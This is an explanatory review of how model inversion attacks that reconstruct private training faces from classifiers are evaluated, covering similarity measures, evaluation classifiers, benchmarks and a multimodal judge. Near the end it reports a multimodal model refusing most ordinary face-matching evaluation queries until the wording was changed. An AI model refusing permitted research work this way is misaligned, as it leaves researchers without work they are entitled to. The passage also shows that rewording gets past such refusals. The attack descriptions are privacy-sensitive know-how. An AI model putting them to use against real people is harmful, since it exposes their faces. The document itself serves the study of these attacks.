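The attacker only needs to query the target model, and once G is trained, each reconstruction takes a single pass through G. The public photographs came from CelebA. Yang and colleagues removed the 296 celebrities who also appear in FaceScrub, leaving 195,727 images, so G was not trained on photographs of anyone whose face it would reconstruct.

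Most of the 530 scores are close to zero, and their differences are too small for G to use easily. The attack therefore takes the logarithm of each score and adds a constant, which approximately recovers the raw values before they were converted into scores that add up to 1. For example, scores of 0.001 and 0.0001 differ by only 0.0009, but their logarithms differ by 2.3.

Many services return only the highest scores. Yang and colleagues model this by keeping the m largest scores and setting the rest to zero. For m = 2, the list (0.6, 0.05, 0.06, 0.2, 0.09) becomes (0.6, 0, 0, 0.2, 0). An inversion network trained on complete lists produced meaningless pictures when most of the scores were set to zero. The researchers fixed this by setting scores to zero in the same way during training.

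With 10 scores, the network produced a recognisable but generic face of the person, and more scores brought back more detail. The side view, for example, came back as a frontal face at both 10 and 50 scores. With a single score, the attack has only the class to work from, and the network drew everyone from the front, whatever poses their training photographs showed. Training the classifier on fewer people had a similar effect, because it then returns fewer scores.

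The results also depended on the public data. Training G on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of objects and animals, produced much worse faces. The researchers suggest that the target model's scores for such pictures contain too little information about facial features for G to learn from.

Yang and colleagues mostly compared pictures by eye, but also reported the average reconstruction error on FaceScrub photographs that the classifier had not trained on. When they trained G on the classifier's own training photographs, the error was 0.1072. Adding CelebA to G's training data reduced it to 0.0083. The target model and its scores were the same in both cases. The error therefore depends heavily on how well the attacker has trained G to generate faces, so a large error does not show that the scores are harmless.

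### Four ways to measure the difference

Studies of reconstruction attacks commonly use four measures of similarity between the original picture A and its reconstruction B. All four require the original, so researchers can use them to evaluate an attack, but the attacker cannot. *FedPix* (2026) makes this point about three of them.

Mean squared error (MSE) subtracts each pixel of B from the matching pixel of A, squares the differences and averages them over all n pixels:

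$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(A_i-B_i)^2$$

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same error on a logarithmic scale, in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1, it is

$$\text{PSNR} = -10\log_{10}(\text{MSE})$$

An MSE of 0.1 gives 10 decibels and an MSE of 0.01 gives 20, so higher values mean a closer match.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern. The formula in *Beyond Anonymization* (2025) amounts to a factor for brightness multiplied by a factor for contrast and pattern:

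$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_A\mu_B+C_1}{\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2+C_1} \times \frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

Here μ is the average brightness of a picture and σ² its variance, which measures contrast. The covariance $\sigma_{AB}$ is high when the two pictures are light and dark in the same places. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by a number close to zero. Identical pictures score 1.

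Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes the reconstruction and the original picture through a neural network trained on images and measures the distance between the network's internal activations for the two. A lower value means the pictures are more alike. *LightSplit* (2026) points out that LPIPS depends less than mean squared error (MSE) on exact pixel alignment.

A recognisable face can score badly on these measures. Suppose a portrait's pixels average 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.15 and no pixel above 0.75, and the reconstruction is the same portrait with every pixel brighter by 0.25. Anyone who knows the person would recognise it, but its MSE is 0.0625 and its PSNR is 12.0 decibels. A blank grey rectangle with every pixel at 0.35 has an MSE of 0.0225 and a PSNR of 16.5 decibels, so both measures rate it as the better reconstruction. SSIM ranks the two correctly,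 giving the bright portrait about 0.87 and the rectangle nearly zero. But if the reconstruction shows the same person with their head turned, its light and dark areas no longer line up with the original's, which lowers the covariance and therefore SSIM.

MSE puts sharp pictures at a particular disadvantage. A reconstruction with the same average brightness and contrast as the original, but with its details in unrelated places, has an MSE of 2σ², where σ² is the variance of the original's pixel values. A featureless picture with the right average brightness has half that error, σ².

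Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern in their benchmark, which ran ten attacks and compared the reconstructions with training photographs of the same class. The table gives their results for four attacks on a classifier trained on 20,000 CelebA images. DeepDream searches over pixels, as the 2015 attack does, but adds a penalty that favours smooth pictures.

| Attack | SSIM (higher is closer) | PSNR (higher is closer) | MSE (lower is closer) |
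|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 attack by Fredrikson and colleagues | 0.023 | 9.0 | 0.126 |
| DeepDream | 0.346 | 14.0 | 0.041 |
| Face generator, from *The Secret Revealer* | 0.162 | 10.7 | 0.088 |
| Inversion network by Yang and colleagues | 0.328 | 14.3 | 0.039 |

Judging by eye, Wen and colleagues found that the attacks using face generators produced the best pictures and that DeepDream did poorly. Yet DeepDream scored better than the generator attack on all three measures of similarity to the original picture, with about half the MSE.

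Backgrounds can cause the opposite error. When much of a picture is black, a failed reconstruction can score well because its background matches, so *LightSplit* also reports the measures for the foreground alone. *PrivHAR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for hiding people's identities in video, likewise calculates SSIM only within the region of interest. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday recommend pairing any measure of image similarity with a test of whether the reconstruction reveals the private information, such as the person's identity.

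Similarity scores also need a baseline, because any two portraits are somewhat similar. *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (2024) uses the average similarity between different test images. If a reconstruction is no closer to its original than this average, the score is no evidence that the attack recovered that particular picture. For faces, a stricter baseline would be the similarity between the original and a typical face of the same sex and age.

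### How well the measures agree with people

In *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023) tested whether the usual measures rank models in the same order as people do. Their attacks use gradients rather than confidence scores. In federated learning, several parties train a model together without sharing their data. Each party sends a server its gradients, which describe how its images would change the model's weights. An attacker who sees the gradients searches for images that would produce the same ones.

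They used five image collections: CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 and Imagenette, which show everyday objects and animals; CelebA, which shows faces; and Stanford Dogs, which shows dog breeds. For each collection they trained 14 classifiers, combining two network designs with seven training methods. Some of the methods altered the images, and two were defences that either added noise to the gradients or pruned them.

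Five people judged each reconstruction, and the majority decided. For everyday objects, the judges chose from 20 possible classes, including the right one, or answered "none". The reconstruction counted as a leak if the majority chose the original's class. Naming a celebrity or a dog breed is much harder, so for those collections the judges saw the original next to a reconstruction and said whether both showed the same person or breed. The researchers mixed in mismatched pairs to discourage judges from always answering "yes". For each classifier, people judged 600 reconstructions from CIFAR-100, 700 from Caltech-101 and 100 from each of the other collections.

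Sun and colleagues ranked the 14 classifiers from leakiest to safest by the share of reconstructions that people recognised. They then used Kendall's τ to compare this human ranking with the ranking by each measure. τ is the share of classifier pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table leaves out minus signs, which appear only because some measures fall as pictures become more alike. It includes FID, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images, and SemSim, the measure that Sun and colleagues developed.

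| Images | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | SemSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Caltech-101 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Imagenette | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

The 14 classifiers form 91 pairs, and on CIFAR-100, SSIM ranked about 59 of these pairs the same way people did, compared with about 64 for LPIPS and 71 for FID. Someone who used SSIM to choose the safer of two models would therefore have disagreed with human judges about a third of the time.

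Of the older measures, FID agreed best with human judgment on CIFAR-100 but worst on the faces in CelebA, where the two were almost unrelated. On faces, PSNR, a simple pixel comparison, agreed with people better than LPIPS did, although LPIPS was designed to match human perception.

With only 14 classifiers, τ for a random ordering would vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.20. SSIM's τ of 0.29 on CIFAR-100 is therefore hard to distinguish from chance, and a gap as small as the one between 0.53 and 0.45 on CelebA means little. Stronger evidence is that none of the older measures reached 0.6 on any of the five collections.

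### SemSim, a measure trained on human judgments

SemSim is a neural network that turns each picture into a list of features. The SemSim score is the distance between the features of the original and those of the reconstruction, so a low score indicates a leak. Sun and colleagues trained it on sets of three pictures, consisting of an original x, a reconstruction $x^+$ that people recognised and a reconstruction $x^-$ that they did not. The loss for each set is

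$$\max\{d(x,x^+)-d(x,x^-)+\alpha,\;0\}$$

where d is the distance between features and the margin α was 1. If the recognisable reconstruction is at a distance of 0.8 and the unrecognisable one at 1.5, the loss is 0.8 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.3, and training pushes them further apart. The loss reaches zero once the unrecognisable picture is at least 1 further from the original than the recognisable one.

To test whether SemSim transfers to new kinds of images, the researchers trained it on four of the collections and tested it on the fifth. The table's values come from these tests, and SemSim agreed best with people on all five. It also transferred to other attacks. After training on labels from one gradient attack, it reached a τ of 0.73 to 0.75 on CIFAR-100 reconstructions from three others, while the best older measure reached 0.50 to 0.54. When trained on only 50 originals, each with 14 reconstructions,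 it still did better than PSNR and FID.

These attacks all invert gradients, and when they fail they tend to produce noise or an unrecognisable blur. Attacks that use a face generator tend instead to produce a clear picture of the wrong person. SemSim learned to separate recognisable pictures from unrecognisable ones, and doing that well does not show that it can tell two similar-looking people apart. The judgments on CelebA did concern identity, but those reconstructions also came from gradients. Sun and colleagues warn that SemSim may do worse on images very different from its training data, and suggest collecting more varied labels.

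### Human judgment in later studies

Researchers have since used the 2023 findings in several ways. *Enabling Privacy-Aware AI-Based Ergonomic Analysis* (2025) uses SemSim as its main privacy measure for video that disguises factory workers, though this video is very different from the images SemSim was trained on. *PrivHAR-Bench* keeps SSIM and PSNR but adds the share of faces that a detection program can no longer find.

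In *GUIDE*, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) used DreamSim, another learned measure of visual similarity. Their method cleans up the noisy pictures from gradient attacks with a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise) trained on public images. The cleaned pictures were up to 46% more similar to the originals by DreamSim, and Carletti and colleagues treat this gain as increased privacy leakage. But the diffusion model adds plausible detail learned from other people's images, so a picture can become more realistic without revealing more about the victim. Cleaning may help an attacker recognise something the gradients had already leaked, but a similarity score can't separate that from invented detail. To check whether it helps, researchers could ask people to pick the original from a line-up of similar pictures, before and after the cleaning.

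Studies of face de-identification, which alters photographs so that others cannot recognise the people in them, disagree about whether LPIPS matches human judgment. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes it as correlating strongly with human judgment. It finds that SSIM is still the most widely reported measure of image quality, used in about 30% of studies, even though it agrees poorly with people's judgments of generated faces. In *How Private is Private?* (2026), human raters' responses did not follow LPIPS, but that comparison used only twelve data points. The raters also agreed poorly on how natural the faces looked, with a score of 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the conventional minimum.

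Part of the disagreement may come from asking people different questions. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) accepts that LPIPS predicts human judgments of similarity far better than SSIM or PSNR does, but concludes that "none of these is a reliable proxy for recognition utility", meaning whether a face-recognition system can still identify the person. It instead measures how close the original and compressed pictures are in the features such a system uses.

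People disagree with one another, so Ho and colleagues, who used human labels to check a multimodal judge, kept only the pictures on which at least three of four people agreed. Human judges also cost too much to use on every reconstruction. Sun and colleagues therefore tried a classifier instead, ranking the CIFAR-100 models by how many reconstructions it assigned to the right class. When the classifier was 82% accurate on ordinary test images, its ranking agreed with the human one at a τ of 0.70, almost as well as SemSim's did. When it was 65% accurate, τ fell to 0.50.

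## A second classifier as the judge of face reconstructions

Zhang and colleagues wanted to evaluate attacks on a large scale, so in *The Secret Revealer* they used a classifier instead of human judges to assess reconstructed faces. Sun and colleagues also replaced human judges with a classifier four years later.

### Training the judge and counting matches

The method has five steps:

1. Divide a collection of faces by person, so that nobody appears in both the private and the public part.
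2. Train the target model on the private photographs.
3. Train a different network, the evaluation classifier, to recognise the same people.
4. Attack the target model once or more for each person, using only the target model and the public photographs.
5. Give every reconstruction to the evaluation classifier and count how often it names the intended person.

The result is the attack accuracy. For N reconstructions $x_i^r$, each meant to show person $y_i$, it is

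$$\text{attack accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_k P_E(k|x_i^r) = y_i\right]$$

where $P_E(k|x)$ is the score that the evaluation classifier E gives person k, and the bracket counts 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. This is the top-1 version. The top-5 version counts a success whenever the intended person is among the five highest scores. With the 1,000 people in the usual CelebA test, guessing at random gives 0.1% for top-1 and 0.5% for top-5.

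Zhang and colleagues require the judge to be very accurate. It must also differ from the target model, because a reconstruction may contain meaningless features that happen to suit that model. They trained face.evoLVe, a leading face-recognition network, first on a large collection of celebrity photos and then on photos of the private people, whom it identified with 96% accuracy. Chen, Kahla and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, describe such a judge as "a proxy for a human observer or an oracle".

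Using a classifier is cheaper than paying people to judge the pictures. Some later studies produce 50 pictures for each of 530 people, or 26,500 in all. At the 8 cents per task that Fredrikson and colleagues paid, having three workers judge each picture would cost about $6,400 for one target model. A classifier needs only one pass per picture. Anyone who runs the same judge on the same pictures will also get the same score. Most importantly, the attack has no access to the judge, so it cannot directly raise the judge's scores.

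Attack accuracy is also a much harder test than the 2015 line-up. A picture that fits 7% of people would pass the line-up 87% of the time. Among 1,000 people, the same picture would fit about 70, so even an ideal classifier would identify the right person only 1.4% of the time.

### What the judge caught

Zhang and colleagues compared their generator attack with the 2015 attack and with a baseline that produced realistic faces from public data without using the target model. The table shows attack accuracy on three target models.

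| Target model | 2015 attack | Public data only | Generator attack | Generator attack, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0% | 0% | 28% | 53% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 44% | 72% |
| face.evoLVe | 0% | 0% | 46% | 76% |

The target models assigned every picture from the 2015 attack to the intended person, although the pictures were meaningless patterns. The second classifier, which was meant to catch this error, assigned almost none of them to that person. The public-data baseline scored zero on the same test, so realistic skin and eyes were not enough to pass.

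That baseline matters more when the attacker already has a damaged photograph of the victim. When a mask covered the middle of the face, filling the gap from public data alone gave 34%, and the generator attack on VGG16 gave 78%. The target model therefore accounts for at most 44 points of that result. With a blurred photograph, the figures were 6% and 43%.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues on handwritten digits shows how a judge trained on more classes than the target model can catch mistakes that the target model misses. The target model was trained only on the digits 0 to 4, and the public data contained only 5 to 9. When the generator attack tried to reconstruct a 0, it tended to produce a 6. The target model had no class for 6 and classified it as a 0. The judge, trained on all ten digits, rejected it, and the attack scored just 8% across all the target digits.

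The face judge has no such extra classes. It learned to distinguish the people in the private data from one another, so it must assign every picture to one of them, even a clear picture of a stranger. Usually it would assign the stranger to someone other than the victim, and the attack would count as a failure. But if the stranger shares the features that both classifiers use to identify the victim, the picture counts as a success.

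### From 46% to above 90%

Chen and colleagues improved the generator by training it with the target model's scores for the public photographs, so that it learned features useful for telling the private people apart. For each person, they also searched for a distribution of latent codes, described by a mean and a spread, rather than the single code earlier attacks looked for. Attack accuracy on face.evoLVe reached 81%, compared with 31% for the older generator attack.

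The older attack had scored 46% in the paper that introduced it. Part of the drop may come from a change in scoring, because Zhang and colleagues kept only the best of their five searches per person, while Chen and colleagues averaged all five. Scores changed little when the scoring rule stayed the same. On VGG16, Chen and colleagues' attack scored 72% in their own test and between 73% and 74% in two later papers by other groups.

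All these tests used pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. In *Plug & Play Attacks*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) attacked models that take 224 by 224 pixels. They used a StyleGAN2 generator already trained on 70,000 portraits from Flickr (the FFHQ collection) and did not adapt it to the target model, so the same generator works against any face classifier.

They also replaced the identity loss. The gradient of the usual loss with respect to the intended class's raw value is y − 1, where y is that class's score. At a score of 0.99 the gradient is only −0.01, so the search almost stops, even if the face is still wrong. The new loss, a distance from hyperbolic geometry, keeps a usable gradient at high scores. On one FaceScrub model, attack accuracy was 94% with the new loss and 76% with the old one.

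The attack's last stage keeps the 50 of 200 pictures per person whose scores stay highest under random cropping. Dropping this stage lowered accuracy from 94% to 80%. The stage uses only the target model, yet it selects pictures that the judge is more likely to accept, so a score that stays high under cropping carries some information that a single high score does not.

The judge was Inception-v3, a general image classifier, which recognised 96.2% of held-out FaceScrub photographs. In a direct comparison on a ResNet-18 target, Plug & Play reached 88%, the older generator attack 13% and Chen and colleagues' attack 6%. *Variational Model Inversion Attacks* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2022) had called for reconstructions that are realistic and diverse as well as accurate, and its attack reached 62%. Struppek and colleagues nevertheless urged the development of additional measures that "include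 a human factor". Smith and colleagues were still using Plug & Play in 2026, when they ran it on 100 people per model.

In *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues use the term overfitting for reconstructions that score well only on the target model. Such a reconstruction has adapted to the random variation and noise in the target model's weights and misses the person's features, much as an overfitted classifier has learned random quirks of its training data. They passed 1,500 reconstructions from Chen and colleagues' attack through a second classifier. For 26.7% of them, the identity loss was low on the target model but high on the second classifier.

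To fix this, they trained three smaller networks to imitate the target model's outputs on public photographs, then searched for a picture that scores well on all four networks. They also changed the loss. The usual loss falls when the raw score for the intended person rises, but it also falls when the scores for other people drop, which need not bring the picture any closer to the intended person. The new loss uses only the intended person's score, plus a penalty that keeps the picture's features in a normal range. With both changes, attack accuracy on face.evoLVe rose from 81.4% to 93.2%, the first result above 90% on the standard CelebA test. On a ResNet-152 target, it rose from 80.5% to 92.9%, and the new loss alone raised it to 92.5%.

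A fifth network is more likely to classify an image as the target person if four others already do. This may be because the image shows the person better or because it exploits weaknesses the networks share, and attack accuracy rises in both cases. The 93.2% score also comes from a target model with the same architecture as the judge, although the similar score on ResNet-152 suggests this made little difference.

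Peng, Han and colleagues later improved Plug & Play by adjusting the generator towards its own best pictures, which raised the attack's accuracy on a CelebA model from 80.8% to 88.5% (*Pseudo-Private Data Guided Model Inversion Attacks*).

### Distance to the nearest photograph

Attack accuracy treats a vague likeness and a near-copy alike, so most studies also report a feature distance. The evaluation classifier turns each picture into a list of features f(x), taken from the layer just before its scores. The nearest-neighbour distance is the gap between a reconstruction and the closest private photograph of the intended person, averaged over all reconstructions:

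$$\delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{x \in X_{y_i}} \left\| f(x_i^r) - f(x) \right\|$$

Here $X_{y_i}$ is the set of private photographs of person $y_i$. Some papers square the distance. Zhang and colleagues also measured the distance to the average of the person's photographs. On VGG16, the 2015 attack's meaningless patterns were closer to that average (2,256) than the baseline's realistic faces (2,425). Neither method had recovered anyone, so the difference means little.

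A distance computed by the judging classifier is also poor confirmation of its classification, since any feature that distorts one can distort the other. Struppek and colleagues therefore added a distance from FaceNet, a face-recognition network trained on a separate collection. For their attacks on FaceScrub models, this distance was about 0.7. Real photographs of the same person are 0.63 apart on average, and the researchers took the small difference as a sign of success. But the comparison favours the attack, because 0.7 is the distance to the nearest photograph, while 0.63 is an average over all pairs. The researchers used the average because the collections contain near-duplicates, which would have made the nearest distance between real photographs misleadingly small.

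### Fréchet inception distance

The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which appeared above as one of the measures that Sun and colleagues tested, compares two whole sets of pictures. A network trained on everyday objects turns every picture into features, and the formula compares the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features in the private photographs (p) and the reconstructions (r):

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_p-\mu_r\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_p+\Sigma_r-2(\Sigma_p\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\right)$$

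Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the FID reduces to $(\mu_p-\mu_r)^2+(\sigma_p-\sigma_r)^2$, where σ is the standard deviation. If the private photographs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reconstructions have mean 3 and standard deviation 2, the FID is 9 + 1 = 10. A lower value means the reconstructions as a group look more like the private photographs and vary about as much.

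FID ignores identity. If someone swapped all the reconstructions between people, attack accuracy would collapse and FID would not change at all.

Chen and colleagues found that pictures the judge assigned to the intended person also tended to have a lower FID. They therefore computed FID only on these successes, so that it would add something to attack accuracy. Struppek and colleagues object that an attack with a few good pictures and many failures can then get an excellent FID. They computed FID on all the pictures, but they doubt that an attack needs a low one, because an attacker who wants to identify someone does not need the full range of ages and lighting in the training photographs.

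### The knowledge extraction score

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023), in *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, reversed the roles of real and reconstructed pictures by training a new classifier, the surrogate, only on the reconstructions, each labelled with the person it was meant to show. They tested the surrogate on the private photographs. The knowledge extraction score is the share of these photographs that the surrogate labels correctly.

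Unlike attack accuracy, this score is checked against true identities, because the evaluator knows who is in each private photograph. If the reconstructions carried no information about who is who, the surrogate would be right about once in 530 tries (0.2%) on FaceScrub. A score far above that shows that the attack extracted some of this information, but not that a person would recognise anyone, since the surrogate may learn from patterns that people cannot see.

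The researchers used Plug & Play to attack FaceScrub models trained with and without defences. The MID defence limits how much information about the input reaches the output. BiDO makes the model's internal features depend less on the input and more on the label. Negative label smoothing sets the training target slightly above 1 for the correct person and slightly below 0 for everyone else.

| Target model | Attack accuracy | Knowledge extraction score |
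|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.3% | 61.2% |
| MID | 92.0% | 73.0% |
| BiDO | 45.4% | 59.3% |
| Negative label smoothing | 14.3% | 16.5% |

BiDO blocks about half of the attack as measured by attack accuracy, which falls 49 points, but almost none of it as measured by the extraction score, which falls 2 points. MID makes the extraction score higher than it is with no defense. The two measures may disagree because the surrogate is trained on 50 pictures of each person, and it can learn what the pictures have in common even if the judge rejects half of them. Struppek and colleagues attacked each model only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the gap between BiDO's two results is hard to explain by chance.

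### MIBench and the limits of a standard test

By 2024, scores from different papers were hard to compare. The table shows how the attack by Chen and colleagues performed in different set-ups.

| Who ran the test | Private photographs | Generator's photographs | Pixels per side | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | CelebA | other people in CelebA | 64 | 72% |
| Chen and colleagues | CelebA | FFHQ | 64 | 36% |
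| Qiu and colleagues | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 64 | 40% |
| Qiu and colleagues | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 224 | 25% |
| Struppek and colleagues (2022) | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 224 | 6% |

*MIBench* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) is a shared toolbox of 12 attacks and 7 defences. Its nine "evaluation protocols" are top-1 and top-5 attack accuracy, two nearest-neighbour distances (one computed with the judge and one with FaceNet), FID, and four measures of how realistic and varied the pictures of each person are. It includes the last four because attack accuracy ignores variety, so five copies of one accepted picture would score 100%.

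In the main comparison, every attack targets a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, starts from the same public faces and produces five pictures per person. The same second classifier judges all the pictures, so a difference in score reflects the attack and not the set-up. The table shows three of the attacks. PLG-MI picks the public faces that the target model scores highest for each private person and trains its generator on them.

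| Attack and pixels per side | Attack accuracy | Distance, judge | Distance, FaceNet | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Secret Revealer*, 64 | 15.3% | 2,443 | 1.30 | 92 |
| Plug & Play, 64 | 84.4% | 1,375 | 0.66 | 31 |
| PLG-MI, 64 | 99.8% | 967 | 0.49 | 74 |
| *The Secret Revealer*, 224 | 7.3% | 135 | 1.33 | 120 |
| Plug & Play, 224 | 91.3% | 168 | 0.77 | 46 |
| PLG-MI, 224 | 92.6% | 136 | 0.73 | 118 |

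PLG-MI leads clearly on small images, but its lead over Plug & Play almost disappears on large ones, a change that papers testing only one size could not have found.

The shared test also shows that accuracy and FID often rank attacks differently. PLG-MI has the best accuracy but a much worse FID than Plug & Play, a gap that Qiu and colleagues attribute to Plug & Play's stronger generator. Across all 12 attack variants on small pictures, the two measures put 35 of the 66 pairs in the same order and 31 in the opposite order. The link that Chen and colleagues saw between accuracy and FID therefore does not hold when comparing attacks with different generators.

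On large pictures, the judge's features place reconstructions from *The Secret Revealer* closer to the real photographs than those from Plug & Play, even though the judge accepts only 7% of the *Secret Revealer* pictures and 91% of Plug & Play's. This is possibly because poor pictures produce weak features, which lie at a moderate distance from everyone's. FaceNet's features place Plug & Play closer, in agreement with attack accuracy.

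PLG-MI's reconstructions scored 99.8%, higher than the judge's 99.3% accuracy on held-out real photographs of the same people. Real photographs include odd angles and bad lighting, while the attack searches for whatever most strongly signals the person to a classifier. Such a high score therefore shows that the reconstructions contain features a classifier uses to identify the victim, but it doesn't show whether they look like the victim.

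Standardising the test cannot settle whether the judge identifies people correctly. If the judge accepts a picture of the wrong person, everyone who repeats the test will count the same false success. Top-1 accuracy, top-5 accuracy and one of the distances all come from that judge, so their agreement adds little evidence. FID and the measures of variety use a network trained on everyday objects. FaceNet is more independent, but it gives a distance between faces, and there is no agreed cut-off for treating two faces as the same person.

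The judge also learns from the same photographs as the target model. Struppek and colleagues, in *Plug & Play Attacks*, point out that a classifier only needs to learn a combination of features that no other class shares, and may ignore the rest of the face. Suppose only one man in the private set has both a grey beard and round glasses. Both classifiers may learn to recognise him this way, and the judge would then accept a picture of any other man who has both. Ho and colleagues later measured how often judges of this kind accept the wrong person, and Smith and colleagues checked whether a second evaluator gives the same result on defended models.

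## Twenty-seven attack set-ups scored again by a multimodal model

Ho and colleagues collected 71,880 reconstructions from published attacks to find out how often evaluation classifiers accept pictures of the wrong person. They used a multimodal model, a general model that processes both images and text, to judge whether each reconstruction showed the same person as a set of real photographs. For the Plug & Play attack on a ResNet-18 face classifier, the success rate was 91.39% according to the evaluation classifier and 28.37% according to the multimodal model. The reliability of the lower figure depends on how often the multimodal model is wrong.

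### Changes that a classifier does not notice

Most research on fooling image classifiers studies changes too small for people to see, such as faint noise that makes the classifier change its answer. *Adversarial Attack Type I* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) calls such altered images Type II adversarial examples and describes the opposite case, Type I. A Type I example differs so much from the original that people would put it in another class, yet the classifier's answer stays the same. In the paper's illustration, a handwritten-digit classifier with 98.64% test accuracy correctly labels a 3, and it still answers 3 after the attack turns the image into an 8.

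A Type I example x′, made from an original x, meets two conditions:

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f_{oracle}(x') \neq f_{oracle}(x)$$

Here f is the classifier. Ho and colleagues point out that the same two conditions define a false positive in model inversion, where f is the target model, x is a real photograph of the victim and x′ is the reconstruction.

Tang and colleagues attribute these errors to features that the classifier never learned to use. Suppose people tell two kinds of object apart by features 1 and 2, while a classifier gets every training example right using features 1 and 3. Changing feature 2 can then turn one kind of object into the other without affecting the classifier. To demonstrate this, the researchers trained a small network to say which of two spheres a point lies on in 100-dimensional space. The network made fewer than one error per 10,000 random points,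 but its design made it ignore ten of the directions. By moving a point only in those directions, the researchers took it from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's output. An evaluation classifier that recognises 96% of real photographs could also ignore features that people use.

Ho and colleagues call false positives and Type I examples mathematically equivalent, but the shared definition covers any picture of the wrong person that the classifier accepts, including an ordinary photograph of a lookalike. Meeting it doesn't explain why the classifier accepted the picture, so the argument that something adversarial is involved depends on experiments.

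### Why a second classifier repeats the error

Pictures that fool one network often fool another. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) altered images at random and kept the changes that raised a network's confidence. Many of the resulting images were meaningless to people, but the network classified them with 99.99% confidence. Some scored equally high on a second network trained on the same data, even one with a different architecture, while others fooled only the first. The images often contained one distinctive part of the predicted object, such as the red stitching of a baseball. The target model and the evaluation classifier also learn the same task from the same data, so they may well rely on the same parts.

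Ho and colleagues tested this with failed reconstructions, in which a reference judge did not recognise the intended person. They ran the evaluation classifier on these and on an equal number of random faces from the public FFHQ collection, labelling each FFHQ face with a random person from the private data. The table shows how often the classifier accepted each kind of picture.

| Attack and private data | Evaluation classifier | Failed reconstructions accepted | Random natural faces accepted |
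|---|---|---|---|
| Plug & Play, FaceScrub | Inception-v3 | 89.04% | 0.94% |
| Plug & Play, FaceScrub | MaxViT | 73.95% | 0.22% |
| PLG-MI, CelebA | FaceNet | 97.55% | 0.00% |

The first classifier accepted failed reconstructions about 95 times as often as it accepted random faces. The attack never used this classifier, so whatever the search added to make the target model accept the images must also have made this classifier accept them.

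The control does not show what that something was. A random face usually differs from the victim in sex, age or hair, so any competent classifier will reject it. A reconstruction might match the victim in all three and still show someone else. The classifier would then accept it because of a visible but insufficient likeness, not a hidden pattern. A better control would use public photographs of people who resemble the victim, chosen by a face-recognition network trained on other people. If the classifier accepted those nearly as often as the failed reconstructions, ordinary resemblance would explain most of the errors.

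The paper calls its reference judge an "oracle" but does not identify it. The oracle was probably the multimodal judge, because in most of the further set-ups to which Ho and colleagues extended the control, the rates are identical to those they obtained with that judge's labels.

### Choosing the multimodal judge

For each reconstruction, Ho and colleagues made one query image, with the reconstruction on one side and four randomly chosen private photographs of the victim on the other. The image also contains the question of whether both sides show the same person. In a short accompanying text, they instructed the model to act as an expert in face recognition, to allow for ageing, lighting, hairstyles and glasses, and to answer only yes or no. The attack's success rate is the share of "yes" answers. Each query cost about 0.03 cents, and the whole collection cost about $21.

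A multimodal model is trained on many general tasks, so it should share fewer blind spots with the target model than a classifier trained on photographs of the same people. Ho and colleagues describe the multimodal model's training data as entirely distinct from the target model's. It is hard to be sure of this when the private photographs show celebrities and come from the public web.

To choose a model, they ran queries in which both sides were real FaceScrub photographs, either of the same person or of different people.

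| Model | Same person: "yes" | Same person: refused | Different people: "yes" | Different people: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 (Google) | 93.84% | 0% | 4.41% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (Alibaba) | 88.51% | 0% | 5.50% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-5 (OpenAI) | 17.50% | 79.83% | 0.09% | 76.86% |
| ChatGPT-5, reworded query | 95.19% | 1.94% | 5.57% | 1.11% |

ChatGPT-5 refused more than three quarters of the queries, and Ho and colleagues chose Gemini 2.0. Their supplement reports that when they later removed the wording about identity, ChatGPT-5 answered nearly every query and did about as well as Gemini. An evaluator who counted refusals as "no" would have concluded from the original prompt that ChatGPT-5 recognised fewer than one in five people, although it could do the task.

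Gemini's scores were fairly stable. For the 28.37% set-up, changing the four reference photographs gave 27.93% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.38 points, and the newer Gemini 2.5 gave 29.08%. Three similar wordings of the question gave 29.19% on average, but with a standard deviation of 3.21 points. That is larger than the 1.82-point difference between two of the target models in Gemini's scores. Gemini rated attacks on MaxViT more successful than attacks on ResNet-18, while the classifier had ranked them the other way round. Ho and colleagues used one wording throughout, which makes the comparison fairer, but a different wording might have changed the order.

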